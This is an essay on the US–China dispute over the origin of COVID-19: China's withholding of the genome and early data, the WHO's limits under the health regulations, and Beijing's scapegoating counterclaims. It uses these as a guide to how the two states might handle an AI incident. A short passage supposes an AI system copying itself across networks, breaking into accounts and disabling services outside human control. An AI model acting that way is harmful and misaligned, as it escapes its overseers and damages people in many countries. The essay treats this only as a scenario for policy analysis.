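# The US–China dispute over the origin of COVID-19 and what it predicts for an AI incident of unclear origin

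## The outbreak, the reporting rules and the question about AI

Doctors first noticed COVID-19, the illness caused by the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, in December 2019 in Wuhan, a city of about 12 million people in central China. Within months it had reached almost every country. Nobody has established how the virus got into people. The United States and China both suffered from the pandemic, and since early 2020 each has accused the other of being the source. Both countries also build powerful AI systems, and some people who think about AI accidents treat COVID-19 as the closest precedent, because it endangered everyone and no one could prove where it came from.

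### The outbreak

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill around 10 December 2019. A 41-year-old Wuhan accountant was previously thought to be the first case, with symptoms starting on 8 December. That illness was a complication of dental work, according to Gale (2021), in *Wuhan’s market reemerges as home of the earliest known COVID case*. The accountant developed COVID-19 on 16 December, after several workers at the city's Huanan seafood market had symptoms. A seller at the market then became the earliest known case. Gale says the seller fell ill on 11 December, while *Genetic tracing of market wildlife and viruses at the epicenter* dates the first reported market case to 10 December. The one-day difference matters little because the first known case was probably not the first infection. The same paper cites estimates that put the first human infection in mid to late November.

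Investigators on a WHO mission later reviewed case histories and found 174 people in Hubei, the province around Wuhan, who had fallen ill in December. *The Huanan Seafood Wholesale Market in Wuhan was the early epicenter* places 164 of them in Wuhan. About a third of the 174 had a known link to the market.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, learned of the cluster from public reports on 31 December. According to its own timeline of the response (WHO, 2020), its China office found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and its system for scanning public sources picked up a media report of the same cases. Some accounts, such as *COVID-19 in Wuhan, China*, say instead that the Chinese authorities notified the WHO that day. The WHO is the better source on what it received, and its timeline lists no such notification,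 though the WHO warns that the list is incomplete. The timeline does list requests to China for information on 1 and 2 January 2020, and information from Chinese officials on 3 January.

By 9 January the Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus, and by the 11th the WHO had its genetic sequences. The Chinese New Year travel rush began on 10 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on the 13th. It was still unclear how easily the virus passed between people. On 14 January the WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but told reporters the same day that limited transmission was certainly possible. China's National Health Commission confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January, and the United States reported its first case on the 21st. On 23 January the authorities locked Wuhan down, stopping travel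 in and out of the city.

That same day, a committee of 15 outside experts convened by the WHO split evenly on whether the outbreak was a global emergency. Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision. A week later the committee said yes, and on 30 January the WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest alarm at the time. There were then 98 cases and no deaths outside China.

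An independent panel that reviewed the crisis for the WHO's member states thought the declaration could have come eight days sooner, as Branswell reported in *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* (2021). The panel also said that the declaration prompted few governments to act, and it called February 2020 "a lost month".

Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts the true toll far higher, at an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the number expected from earlier trends. This figure includes people whose infections no one recorded and people who died of other conditions because hospitals could not treat them. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths.

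### What the WHO can and cannot do

Much of the later argument depends on whether China broke the International Health Regulations (IHR), which require little. They bind every WHO member that does not formally object. The members rewrote them in 2005, after the outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, and the new version took effect in 2007.

Under Article 6 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a government that detects an outbreak must first assess it with a standard decision tool. If the event might amount to an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The 24 hours start at the assessment, not at the first patient, so a state can be disastrously late without missing the deadline if its city officials withhold bad news or its experts take three weeks to reach a decision.

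After notifying, the state must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results, case numbers and the source of the risk where possible. Article 7 extends the duty to any unexpected or unusual event, "irrespective of origin or source", so it covers laboratory accidents as well as sick animals. Neither article mentions individual patient records, samples or genetic sequence files, the raw data that China and foreign investigators later fought over.

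The WHO often hears of an outbreak from someone other than the government concerned, as it did on 31 December. It must then ask the government about the report. The government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide what public health information it has. In January 2020, China provided its first information two days after the WHO's first request. The WHO's timeline does not show whether China acknowledged the request sooner. The WHO must then offer to help assess the danger, and may offer to send a team of experts. The government can decline, but if the danger is large enough, the WHO may then share what it knows with other states while continuing to encourage the government to accept.

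The WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or force a government to hand over data. Its Director-General can declare an emergency even when the affected state disagrees, and can then recommend measures to all states, but the IHR define those recommendations as non-binding advice. Branswell writes that the WHO cannot publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval. That is too strong, since the IHR let it inform other states in several circumstances, including when spread across borders is confirmed. In practice, though, the WHO has reason to avoid criticizing a government whose permission it needs for its next visit.

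The 2021 panel wanted to let the WHO send investigators without waiting for permission. Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, saw the logic but doubted that inspections would achieve much unless refusing them carried a penalty. Lawrence Gostin, a health lawyer at Georgetown University, thought the proposals as a whole still left the WHO with no real power to enforce anything.

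The members amended the rules in 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the new text adds a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and says that the WHO "should", rather than "may", share information about a serious danger when a state turns down its help. States can still refuse help on the ground. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, but not for the United States, which formally rejected them. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, called such rejections misguided when other countries also made them.

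### Washington and Beijing at the end of 2019

When the virus emerged, the United States and China were already in a trade war, which had begun on 6 July 2018 when the United States put a 25 percent tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods. By the end of 2019, according to the South China Morning Post, American tariffs covered more than $360 billion of Chinese imports, and Chinese tariffs covered about $110 billion of American ones. *The US–China trade war and Phase One agreement* (Bown, 2021) calculates that the average duty each country charged the other rose to roughly 20 percent. *U.S.-China Relations* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) describes a rivalry that had spread to technology, finance and education. *“Phase One” Trade Deal Reached, But Unlikely to Defuse Tensions* (Glaser and Flaherty, 2020) adds American naval patrols and a new US law on human rights in Hong Kong as sources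 of tension.

The US and China settled the outline of a "phase one" trade deal in December 2019 and signed it on 15 January 2020, the day Japan told the WHO of its first case. Commentators who were not thinking about a virus still expected tension that year. Writing on New Year's Day in *US-China Relations in 2020*, Shambaugh (2020) welcomed the deal as a brief respite but expected another rough year. One reason was the US presidential election due that November. A commentary in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, predicted in December 2019 that the candidates would compete to be the hardest on China.

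The US government also had fewer of its own people in Beijing to ask. *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) cites figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, showing that its staff in China fell from 47, eight of them American, to 14, three of them American, by December 2019. The programme that trained Chinese outbreak investigators had lost all four of its Americans. Greenberg dates the figure of 47 to March 2019, but *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* (Taylor, 2020) dates the start of the decline to January 2017, so the speed of the decline is uncertain, though its size is not. Two other US agencies with scientific or health programmes had closed their Beijing offices. One of them, the aid agency USAID, said it was getting much less access to Chinese officials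 and that China's model of development did not fit American values.

The CDC insisted that its staffing had not hindered the American response. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Taylor that the problem was Chinese censorship, not a shortage of Americans. Tom Frieden, a former head of the agency, thought that people on the spot might have alerted Washington sooner. No one can know whether a fuller office would have helped, but when the accusations started, each government knew less about the other's health officials than it had a few years before.

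### Terms

A *shared threat* is a danger that harms rival states alike, so each gains if it is contained. An example is mines drifting through a strait that two hostile navies both use. The rivals may still disagree about who laid the mines and who should clear them.

A danger has an *unclear origin* when nobody outside the source, and perhaps nobody at all, can show where it came from or whether someone released it on purpose. For example, if a forest fire crosses a border after destroying the spot where it started, the ash would not show whether lightning, a careless camper or an arsonist caused it.

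*Spillover* occurs when a virus passes from an animal to a human outside a laboratory, as when a farmer catches influenza from ducks. The *lab leak* hypothesis holds that SARS-CoV-2 first infected people through a research accident. For example, a technician could catch a natural bat virus from a badly sealed sample and carry it out of the laboratory. Proof that nobody altered the virus would therefore not clear the Wuhan laboratories, though people often argue as if it would. Deliberate release is a separate and much graver accusation.

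*Attribution* is the work of establishing who or what caused an attack or accident. After a computer break-in, for example, investigators may compare the intruder's code and servers with those that a known group of hackers has used before. The suspect often holds the best evidence, which was a problem for the WHO's expert group on the virus's origin. The group found that the available evidence leaned towards spillover, but WHO (2025) reported that China had not shared the requested early sequences, market records and laboratory information, and that a lab leak therefore also remained possible.

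### The question about AI

Suppose an AI system began copying itself across computer networks, breaking into accounts and knocking out services in several countries, and nobody could show whose it was. A company might have lost control of it, criminals might have stolen and released it, or a government might have built it as a weapon and made the attack look like an accident. For the first hours or days, Washington and Beijing could find it hard to tell which had happened. Would they share what they knew and shut the system down together, or would each suspect the other of a disguised attack?

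An AI breach of unclear origin occurred in 2026. That September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm by accident, through misuse or by acting outside human control.

The US government says China concealed the early COVID-19 outbreak, and the Trump administration blames a laboratory in Wuhan. The Chinese government replies that it shared what it knew, that American politicians wanted a scapegoat, and that investigators should also look at the US Army's laboratories. The international investigators lean towards spillover from animals and say they cannot settle the matter without data that China holds.

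Pessimists expect an AI incident to go the way the pandemic did, with each government quick to accuse the other and withholding its own evidence. Optimists expect a runaway AI system to hurt both countries so quickly and obviously that they would have to work together. A third group doubts that we can learn much from a virus about software, which people can copy, inspect and sometimes switch off.

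## What Washington says China withheld

On 6 May 2020 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo accused China's National Health Commission of covering up the outbreak by destroying virus samples on 3 January. Taiwan News reported that Pompeo also said Beijing was still refusing to share virus isolates, patient specimens and details of the earliest patients.

The American case is strongest on timing. In January 2020, China withheld information, including from the WHO, while President Donald Trump was still praising its response and the WHO praised it publicly all month. If secrecy had already damaged cooperation by then, Beijing cannot blame that damage on the accusations that came later.

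People who say China withheld information often merge three claims that need different evidence, partly because the term "cover-up" fits all of them. *Local delay* means that officials in Wuhan and Hubei held back bad news because they feared punishment. *Central control* means that Beijing decided who could publish what, perhaps for purely domestic reasons, and foreigners didn't get the information as a result. *Deception* means that Beijing told foreign governments or the WHO something it knew was false, in order to mislead them.

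| What people in China had | From | When outsiders got it | Gap | Beijing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a new SARS-like coronavirus | 27 December | 8 January (press), 9 January (official) | 12–13 days | Experts identified the virus on 8 January |
| Nearly complete genome, sent to GenBank | 28 December | 11 January, from a different laboratory | 14 days | The response was "science-based" |
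| Complete genome in a state laboratory | 2 January | 11 January (Zhang), 12 January (official) | 9–10 days | Several laboratories had to check the result |
| Zhang Yongzhen's genome | 5 January | 11 January | 6 days | None |
| Internal warning to prepare for a pandemic | 14 January | Public warning on 20 January | 6 days | Experts established spread between people only on 19 January |
| Detailed patient data | Early January | Late January at the earliest | Over 2 weeks | The report of a delay is "totally untrue" |
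| Partial sequences withdrawn from a US archive | June 2020 | July 2021 | 13 months | An editing error misled the researchers |

### The sequence in the American database

On 24 December doctors at the Central Hospital of Wuhan took lung fluid from a 65-year-old man with pneumonia and sent it to Vision Medicals, a private genetics company in Guangzhou. Three days later the company had most of the genome of a coronavirus that closely resembled SARS. It telephoned the hospital instead of sending a report, and its executives then travelled to Wuhan to talk to hospital and disease-control officials. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported these details in its investigation *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020). BGI, a much larger genetics company, had a similar result from another patient by 29 December. The Japan Times (2020) wrote of the commercial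 laboratories that "none dared go public."

Vision Medicals also shared its data with the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, a state body in Beijing. On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at one of the academy's institutes, submitted a nearly complete sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hardly anyone knew this until January 2024, when Republicans on a House of Representatives committee released a letter from the US health department. According to Dillinger's summary of the letter in *Genetic sequence of coronavirus was submitted to US database*, GenBank found that the submission lacked information needed for publication, and on 31 December it asked Ren to resubmit. It received no answer and dropped the entry from its queue on 16 January. By then it had published a nearly identical sequence from someone else.

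The committee's Republican leaders said the two-week gap showed "why we cannot trust any of the so-called 'facts'" from the Chinese Communist Party. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, thought the submission disproved Beijing's claim that no one had identified the cause by the end of the first week of January. Mueller reports in *Before the coronavirus pandemic, overlooked clues from Chinese scientists* that China's embassy replied only that the country's response had been "science-based, effective and consistent with China's national realities".

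The GenBank entry makes the official chronology look bad. The white paper *Fighting COVID-19* (2020), from China's State Council Information Office, says the Academy of Medical Sciences received its first batch of samples at the start of January and then began looking for the pathogen. One of the academy's researchers had sent a genome abroad several days earlier.

But Ren was not concealing the sequence from Americans when she uploaded it to an American database. Her silence after 31 December is suspicious because an order restricting publication followed on 3 January, though no one has shown that the order stopped her from replying. Mueller notes that Ren's group put the same sequence on GISAID, another international database, on 12 January and sent GenBank a corrected version in early February.

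It is also unclear how widely the news had spread within the Chinese government. Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary biologist at Scripps Research, pointed out that a new virus in one sick man might not have caused his illness, though it would have been reasonable to guess that it had. A researcher at a commercial laboratory that worked with Ren made the same point on a blog in January 2020. The submission is therefore good evidence that Chinese scientists had the answer early, but it does little to show that China's leaders did.

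Meanwhile, the United States had the sequence but did not notice it. GenBank receives thousands of routine submissions a day, and its technical checks did not screen for public health threats. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* concedes that the United States "apparently had no idea" what it had. The committee adds that the US health department handed over the documents only after seven months and the threat of a subpoena.

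Bloom thought immediate publication could have brought vaccines forward by two weeks or more, because Moderna needed only two days to design its vaccine once a sequence was public. That is probably an overestimate, since a company would have had to start on a vaccine three days before the world heard of the outbreak. Testing is a better example of the harm the delay caused, as scientists in Thailand soon discovered.

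### The order of 3 January

The first known order to destroy samples came from Hubei's provincial health commission. An employee of a genetics company told Caixin that a commission official telephoned the company on 1 January and ordered it to stop testing samples from Wuhan, destroy those it had and report any future results to the authorities. Two days later the National Health Commission issued a written order to laboratories across the country.

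U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* reproduces the memo's text, which the American advocacy group obtained by suing the State Department and translated with Google Translate. Laboratories that already held samples had to transfer them to government-designated institutions or destroy them "on the spot". No one could "release any relevant information to the outside world without authorization". The commission warned of inspections and of severe treatment for anyone who disobeyed.

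Beijing does not deny giving the order. Liu Dengfeng, an official at the commission, told reporters on 15 May 2020 that its purpose was to stop an unknown virus from escaping, according to Xinhua's *China's sharing coronavirus strains with international community active and open* (2020). Liu said that Chinese law requires laboratories that fall short of the safety standard to hand over or destroy dangerous samples, and that Pompeo had taken the order out of context.

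Biosafety is a reasonable explanation for China's handling of the samples, because a new SARS-like virus should be kept out of poorly equipped laboratories. A government that feared a leak would do much the same whether or not it had something to hide. But biosafety is a poor reason not to publish the virus's genetic sequence, which is only data and cannot infect anyone.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, found other motives. In the reports collected in *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), people inside the system describe rivalry at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), which promoted staff based on how many papers they published in prestigious journals. Some of them thought its researchers wanted to publish first. Commission officials said they had assigned four state laboratories to work on the genome simultaneously to get an accurate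 result.

According to AP's reconstruction, three of those laboratories soon had the complete genome: the Wuhan Institute of Virology by 2 January, China CDC by the 3rd and the Academy of Medical Sciences just after midnight on the 5th. If accuracy were the only concern, three matching results should have been enough to publish. China officially announced a new coronavirus on 9 January, a day after the Wall Street Journal broke the news, and the genome was still unpublished.

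This is strong evidence of central control, because the national commission wrote the order and applied it nationwide, to the best laboratories as well as the worst. On its own, it does not show that anyone meant to deceive foreigners, because the order also kept information from Chinese doctors and scientists.

The order also did lasting damage to research on the virus's origin, though no one can say how much. Virginie Courtier-Orgogozo, an evolutionary biologist in France, estimated that doctors had sampled at least 100 patients who fell ill in December 2019, while foreign researchers could see only about 20 of the genomes. Intelligence officials told the New York Times that the loss of samples had hampered them, but warned against overstating its importance.

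### Zhang Yongzhen breaks the silence

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received samples from Wuhan by rail on 3 January, the day of the order. By the 5th, his team had sequenced the genome, submitted it to GenBank, and told the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the air. The warning prompted China CDC to raise its internal alert level the next day, but the agency kept the change secret even from many of its own staff. GenBank now had two submissions of the virus's genome awaiting review.

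On 11 January Zhang let Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, post the genome on virological.org, a discussion site for virus researchers, where outsiders could see it for the first time. The state laboratories then worked through the night to get their own sequences approved, and published them on GISAID on the 12th. The same day, the health authorities temporarily shut Zhang's laboratory.

The Chinese government's second white paper on the subject, *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (State Council Information Office, 2025), presents the 12 January release as proof that the government shared information "without reservation", but omits the release on 11 January. AP's sources said that the earlier release had angered officials at China CDC. The National Health Commission did not answer AP's questions about Zhang, so there is no official reply on the closure.

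On 8 January, Thai airport staff stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan. By the 9th, Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a virologist in Bangkok, had sequenced part of a coronavirus from the traveller. She spent the next day looking for a match but found none, because China had not published the genome. When Zhang's sequence appeared, it matched hers perfectly. Thailand reported the case, and the news alarmed Beijing into starting its first nationwide search for patients. By withholding the genome, China had delayed its own response by a couple of days.

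The treatment of Zhang is the clearest evidence that Beijing enforced its control over publication. But it fits poorly with a charge of deception, because the official laboratories released the same information within a day. If Beijing had wanted to keep the genome from foreigners permanently, it could have told those laboratories to stay silent, or disputed Zhang's result.

### Whether the virus spread between people

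Scientists could identify the virus from its genome. The public more urgently needed to know whether it spread between people, and the evidence of local fear is much stronger on that question than on the genome.

On 30 December Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, privately warned colleagues to protect themselves after seeing a laboratory report of SARS. The virus was actually a relative of SARS, but the warning was justified. Three days later, police made Li sign a statement that the warning was "illegal behavior", according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster. National television announced on 2 January that police had punished eight doctors for spreading rumours. "Doctors in Wuhan were afraid," said Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. Li later caught the virus from a patient and died, after which the authorities withdrew the reprimand.

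In Xinhua's *Reality check* (2020), Beijing replies that Li "was not a whistle-blower, and he was not arrested". Li was indeed not arrested, but few careful critics say he was, and his signed confession was enough to frighten other doctors.

China CDC registered no new cases for almost two weeks from 5 January, while hundreds of patients appeared in hospitals across the country. Hubei was holding its two main annual political meetings at the time. A patient counted as a case only after testing positive and having the result confirmed by sequencing in Beijing, and hospital staff had to clear reports with their supervisors first. Kang could not establish whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them.

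Wuhan's mayor at the time, Zhou Xianwang, blamed Beijing, telling state media that local officials could disclose information only with authorisation. Events in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles away, suggest he was at least partly right. On 12 January, a team under the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung found the virus in six members of one family there. Yuen told China CDC offices at every level, but the city did not record its first case until the 19th.

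Beijing's experts also made honest mistakes. Two teams that visited Wuhan in early January looked mainly for severe pneumonia in people with a link to the Huanan market, so they missed mild cases and people who had caught the virus elsewhere. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill by the end of the second visit. Wang Guangfa, who led the second team, came down with COVID-19 soon after getting home.

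The most damaging document for Beijing is a memo recording a confidential teleconference on 14 January. Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials that the outbreak was the "most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". According to the memo, clusters of cases suggested that human-to-human transmission was possible, and every locality had to prepare for a pandemic. The commission then sent out 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

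On 15 January China CDC secretly declared its highest level of emergency. Li Qun, the head of its emergency centre, had just taken charge of a group planning for the emergency when he told state television the same day that "the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission is low". The public warning came on 20 January, when President Xi Jinping first spoke about the virus and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that people were infecting each other. AP estimated that more than 3,000 people caught the virus during almost a week of public silence.

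The State Council Information Office's 2020 white paper gives a milder account of the same teleconference, without the word "pandemic". According to the white paper, the commission "cautioned that there was great uncertainty" and could not rule out further spread, and an expert team concluded only on the night of 19 January that the virus was passing between people.

Beijing can fairly point out that "possible" does not mean "confirmed", and that a WHO official publicly called limited spread between people possible the same day. But it hid how worried it was. Ray Yip, who founded the US CDC's office in China, was inclined to forgive this because officials were taking the right steps, even if their public statements fell short. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, noted that officials who raise a false alarm may be ignored the next time. This is a respectable defence of waiting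 six days before speaking, but not of going on television on the second day to play down the danger.

### What the WHO said in private

AP's second investigation, from June 2020, drew on recordings of internal WHO meetings. WHO staff were privately exasperated while the organization publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and called its transparency "very impressive, and beyond words".

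Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist at the WHO, said "we're going on very minimal information". Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in Beijing, told colleagues that "they're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", China's state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, complained that two to three weeks into the outbreak the WHO had no laboratory diagnosis and no breakdown of patients by age, sex or place. He compared China unfavourably with Congo, which had recently shared data during an Ebola outbreak, and feared a repeat of SARS.

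The recordings suggest that the WHO flattered China in the hope of getting more information from it. Staff worried that if they confronted China, they would lose their access and get Chinese scientists into trouble. The recordings also undercut Trump's claim that the WHO had colluded with Beijing to hide the outbreak, since Beijing was withholding information from the WHO too.

China's foreign ministry called the AP report "totally untrue", according to KFF's *China rejects report that it delayed COVID-19 information sharing with WHO*, a summary of a Reuters story. The WHO declined to answer questions about the recordings without hearing them, and AP would not share them because it feared exposing its sources. Outsiders therefore cannot check the quotations against the recordings, though AP names the senior people it quotes and the foreign ministry did not say which quotations were wrong.

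Beijing's more considered defence is legal. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Lies Debunked* (2020) argues that the IHR only require a government to notify the WHO of an event, and that China went further by sending regular updates from 3 January. This argument leaves out the duty to keep sending detailed information, including laboratory results. Kang nonetheless concluded that China had given the WHO the minimum the law required, and Ryan seems to have agreed. China's legal position is weakest for the period from about 3 to 9 January, when state laboratories had identified the virus but the WHO was still describing a pneumonia of unknown cause.

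The WHO's experience is the best evidence that China's secrecy came before the accusations and did harm apart from them. The WHO had not accused China of anything, but it still got very little from China. Friendly scientists did no better. James Le Duc, who ran a high-security laboratory in Texas, had a formal research agreement with the Wuhan Institute of Virology and publicly praised China's openness. In late January he asked contacts there for virus samples and did not get any, according to emails that U.S. Right to Know obtained. Brookings' *Let's end the COVID-19 blame game*, a commentary from an American think tank that is otherwise sympathetic to cooperation, says that in the same weeks China turned down several offers of help from the US government and the WHO.

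China later opened up somewhat, and although cooperation had been damaged, it continued. On 20 January China let a small WHO team into Wuhan, where Galea found officials "talking openly" about spread between people, and on 30 January it told the United States that American experts could join a WHO mission.

### Did Beijing mean to deceive?

The best case for deception rests on a few days in early January. According to China's 2020 white paper, the head of China CDC telephoned the director of the US CDC on 4 January about the new pneumonia. China CDC had sequenced the virus by 3 January, if the internal data that AP saw are right, but the white paper's summary of the call doesn't mention a genome. When China sent the WHO an update on 5 January, Wuhan was still reporting a pneumonia "of unknown cause", although three state laboratories had the whole sequence by then.

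If an official knew of the results and let foreign counterparts go on believing that the cause was a mystery, that official was misleading them. But it is hard to show who knew. A technician at China CDC first learned of the new virus from the Wall Street Journal. Experts there distrusted the Wuhan Institute's sequence and wanted to verify it. Some of the agency's researchers believed that the virus did not spread easily, because it had an unusual spike protein and Wuhan was reporting no new cases. Censorship by local officials had misled Beijing as well as everyone else.

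Li Qun's television interview is harder to excuse, but it addressed a Chinese audience, which is consistent with a government trying to avoid panic before the New Year holiday and the national political meetings in March. Foreigners heard the same reassurance, and some believed it. Kang reports no instruction in the leaked documents to mislead foreign governments, and says the documents do not explain why China's leaders waited.

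The evidence of central control is more direct, and that control tightened once the emergency was public. Censors removed Caixin's investigation of the withheld genome, according to Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020). In early March the State Council, China's cabinet, required central approval for all COVID-19 research papers so that publications would be coordinated "like moves in a game of chess". Around then Yu Chuanhua, a professor in Wuhan who had told a newspaper about two possible cases from mid-November, contacted the paper again to say that no one could confirm them. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic* dates the freeze on serious work to trace the virus to the first weeks of the outbreak, and mentions infighting among Chinese scientists and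 politicians. Foreign researchers did not get data from swabs taken at the Huanan market until 2023.

A government that hides its mistakes from its own citizens will also hide them from foreigners, who may not care much why. The motive matters for prediction, though, because a government that deliberately lies to its rivals might stop if the consequences became too severe. When officials are afraid to report bad news, their government cannot share it with other countries because it has not yet been acknowledged internally.

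### The sequences that Bloom recovered

Bloom's best-known contribution, from June 2021, shows how easy it is to overinterpret this record. In March 2020, researchers at Wuhan University uploaded data from a diagnostic test they had developed to the Sequence Read Archive, another NIH database. In June 2020, they asked for the data to be withdrawn. *Recovery of Deleted Deep Sequencing Data Sheds More Light* (Bloom, 2021) describes how Bloom found the entries listed in another team's spreadsheet. The archive no longer displayed them, but copies remained on Google's cloud servers, and Bloom guessed their addresses. Bloom used these files to reconstruct partial sequences of 13 viruses that the Wuhan researchers had described as coming from "early in the epidemic".

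The NIH confirmed that it had removed the data at the submitters' request (Chang and Langreth, 2021). Bloom could find no scientific reason for the request. The researchers had told the archive by email that they were updating the data and submitting them to another website, but Bloom could not find the data anywhere else. After the discovery became public, the vice-minister in charge of the National Health Commission's response said instead that the journal had accidentally cut the paper's note on where to find the data, and that the researchers took this to mean they should delete the data too. The sequences reappeared on a Chinese database in July 2021.

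Four years later, *A Critical Reexamination of Recovered SARS-CoV-2 Sequencing Data* (Débarre and Hensel, 2025) made the find look much less dramatic. The samples dated from 30 January 2020, a week after Wuhan locked down, and the collection date was in the spreadsheet that had led Bloom to the data. Scientists already had more than 500 complete genomes from before February, and the Wuhan team had listed the mutations in its published paper. A withdrawal should only have hidden the entries from searches, but the archive deleted them.

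Bloom (2025), in *The Data are Insufficient to Confidently Root the SARS-CoV-2 Phylogenetic Tree*, replied that the dates might be approximate, because the same team had given a single date to other samples it had collected over several months. Bloom also pointed out that the two official reasons for the withdrawal still contradict each other.

Débarre and Hensel are more convincing about the value of the sequences, because their date fits the mutations and data from late January could not reveal much about how the outbreak began. But Bloom is more convincing about the explanations for the withdrawal. The episode is weak evidence of central control. The request came after the State Council's order on publications, but nobody has linked the two, and Bloom accepts that scientists often withdraw data for innocent reasons. The episode is even weaker evidence of deception, because the researchers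 left the mutations in print.

### What the delays cost, and the lost month

Pompeo argued in mid-2020 that Americans were still wearing masks and counting their dead because the Chinese Communist Party had broken its promises. One modelling study gives this some support. It estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer infections if it had introduced its eventual control measures one week before 23 January, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks before. But the study modelled earlier action, which more openness would not have guaranteed. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, Wuhan had a few dozen recognised patients, and it is hard to imagine any government sealing off so large a city on that evidence.

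China's defenders point out that Chinese scientists had the new virus's genome within days of getting a sample, whereas an international effort took months to identify the SARS virus in 2003. In *U.S.-China Relations in the Age of COVID-19* (Hong, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), a report from a Washington think tank with Chinese funding, Sourabh Gupta argues that successes like this "overwhelmingly outweigh the failings". The scientists deserve the praise, but their speed is a weaker defense of the officials, whose orders kept the genome unpublished for longer than the scientists had taken to decode it.

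The better defence of China is that most governments did very little after they were warned. By 24 January every government knew that the virus spread between people, that it had reached other countries and that China thought it dangerous enough to lock down Wuhan. The genome had been public for almost two weeks. Because governments did so little with this information, the independent panel of 2021 called February 2020 a lost month. The United States had nearly two months between Xi's public warning and its own crisis. AP found that in that time Trump ignored staff warnings, while the government sent out faulty test kits and failed to build up medical supplies.

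China's secrecy therefore explains much of the mistrust that followed but only part of the deaths. The concealment in January deprived other countries of perhaps one to three weeks of warning, and most of them then wasted more time than that themselves.

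## What Beijing says: scapegoating, and the claim of a US Army origin

The Chinese government says that in early 2020 it warned the world in time, and that American politicians wasted the warning and then blamed China for the deaths. The State Council Information Office made this case in its white paper of June 2020, which left the question of the virus's origin to scientists. In its second white paper, in April 2025, the office argued that the virus may have come from the United States.

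China's National Health Commission (2025) says two American actions prompted the second paper. In March 2025 a federal court ordered China to pay Missouri $24.49 billion for pandemic losses. In April the White House published a web page blaming China for the virus. China had not defended itself in the Missouri case, and says American courts have no authority over how it handles an epidemic.

### Which parts of Beijing's case stand up

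Beijing says it reported early, and nobody seriously disputes the dates of its first updates to the WHO and calls to the US CDC. But Beijing can't answer the complaint that it held back information, such as the genome, by listing what it released.

Beijing also says it welcomed investigators. In early 2021, 17 international and 17 Chinese experts carried out a 28-day joint study in Wuhan. The State Council Information Office points out that no other country has hosted more than one WHO mission on the virus's origin. That is a fair point, though no other country had a known outbreak in December 2019. China later refused a second study, and in its 2025 white paper it declared the work in China finished.

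Beijing has a stronger case when it criticises the American response. By May 2023 the United States had recorded 1.13 million COVID-19 deaths, 16.4 percent of the deaths reported worldwide, with about 4 percent of the world's people. Part of that gap is due to many poorer countries not recording most of their COVID-19 deaths, but American life expectancy fell by 2.7 years between 2019 and 2021.

Beijing is probably right about the scapegoating too. On 10 February 2020 Trump told Fox Business that the Chinese had "everything under control". By 21 March he was calling China "very secretive". The Cairo Review's *COVID-19* links the change to criticism of his handling of the virus and to the coming election. *U.S.-China Cooperation on Coronavirus Hampered by Propaganda War* (Haenle and Tcheyan, 2020) reports that the administration was also preparing a communications plan that month to focus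 the blame on Beijing. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee sent candidates a 57-page memo advising them to attack China over the virus.

But a politician can make a true accusation for a selfish reason. Trump needed someone to blame, but China's health commission did tell laboratories on 3 January to keep quiet.

The white papers are also selective about China's own record. In 2020 the State Council Information Office wrote that China had "exported" masks and protective suits. In 2025 the office changed the word to "supplied", and the health commission's summary used "offered", although China sold most of this equipment. The 2025 paper praises China for containing more than 100 outbreaks between April 2020 and October 2022. That period ends just before China dropped its restrictions and the virus spread through most of the country.

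### How the accusations escalated

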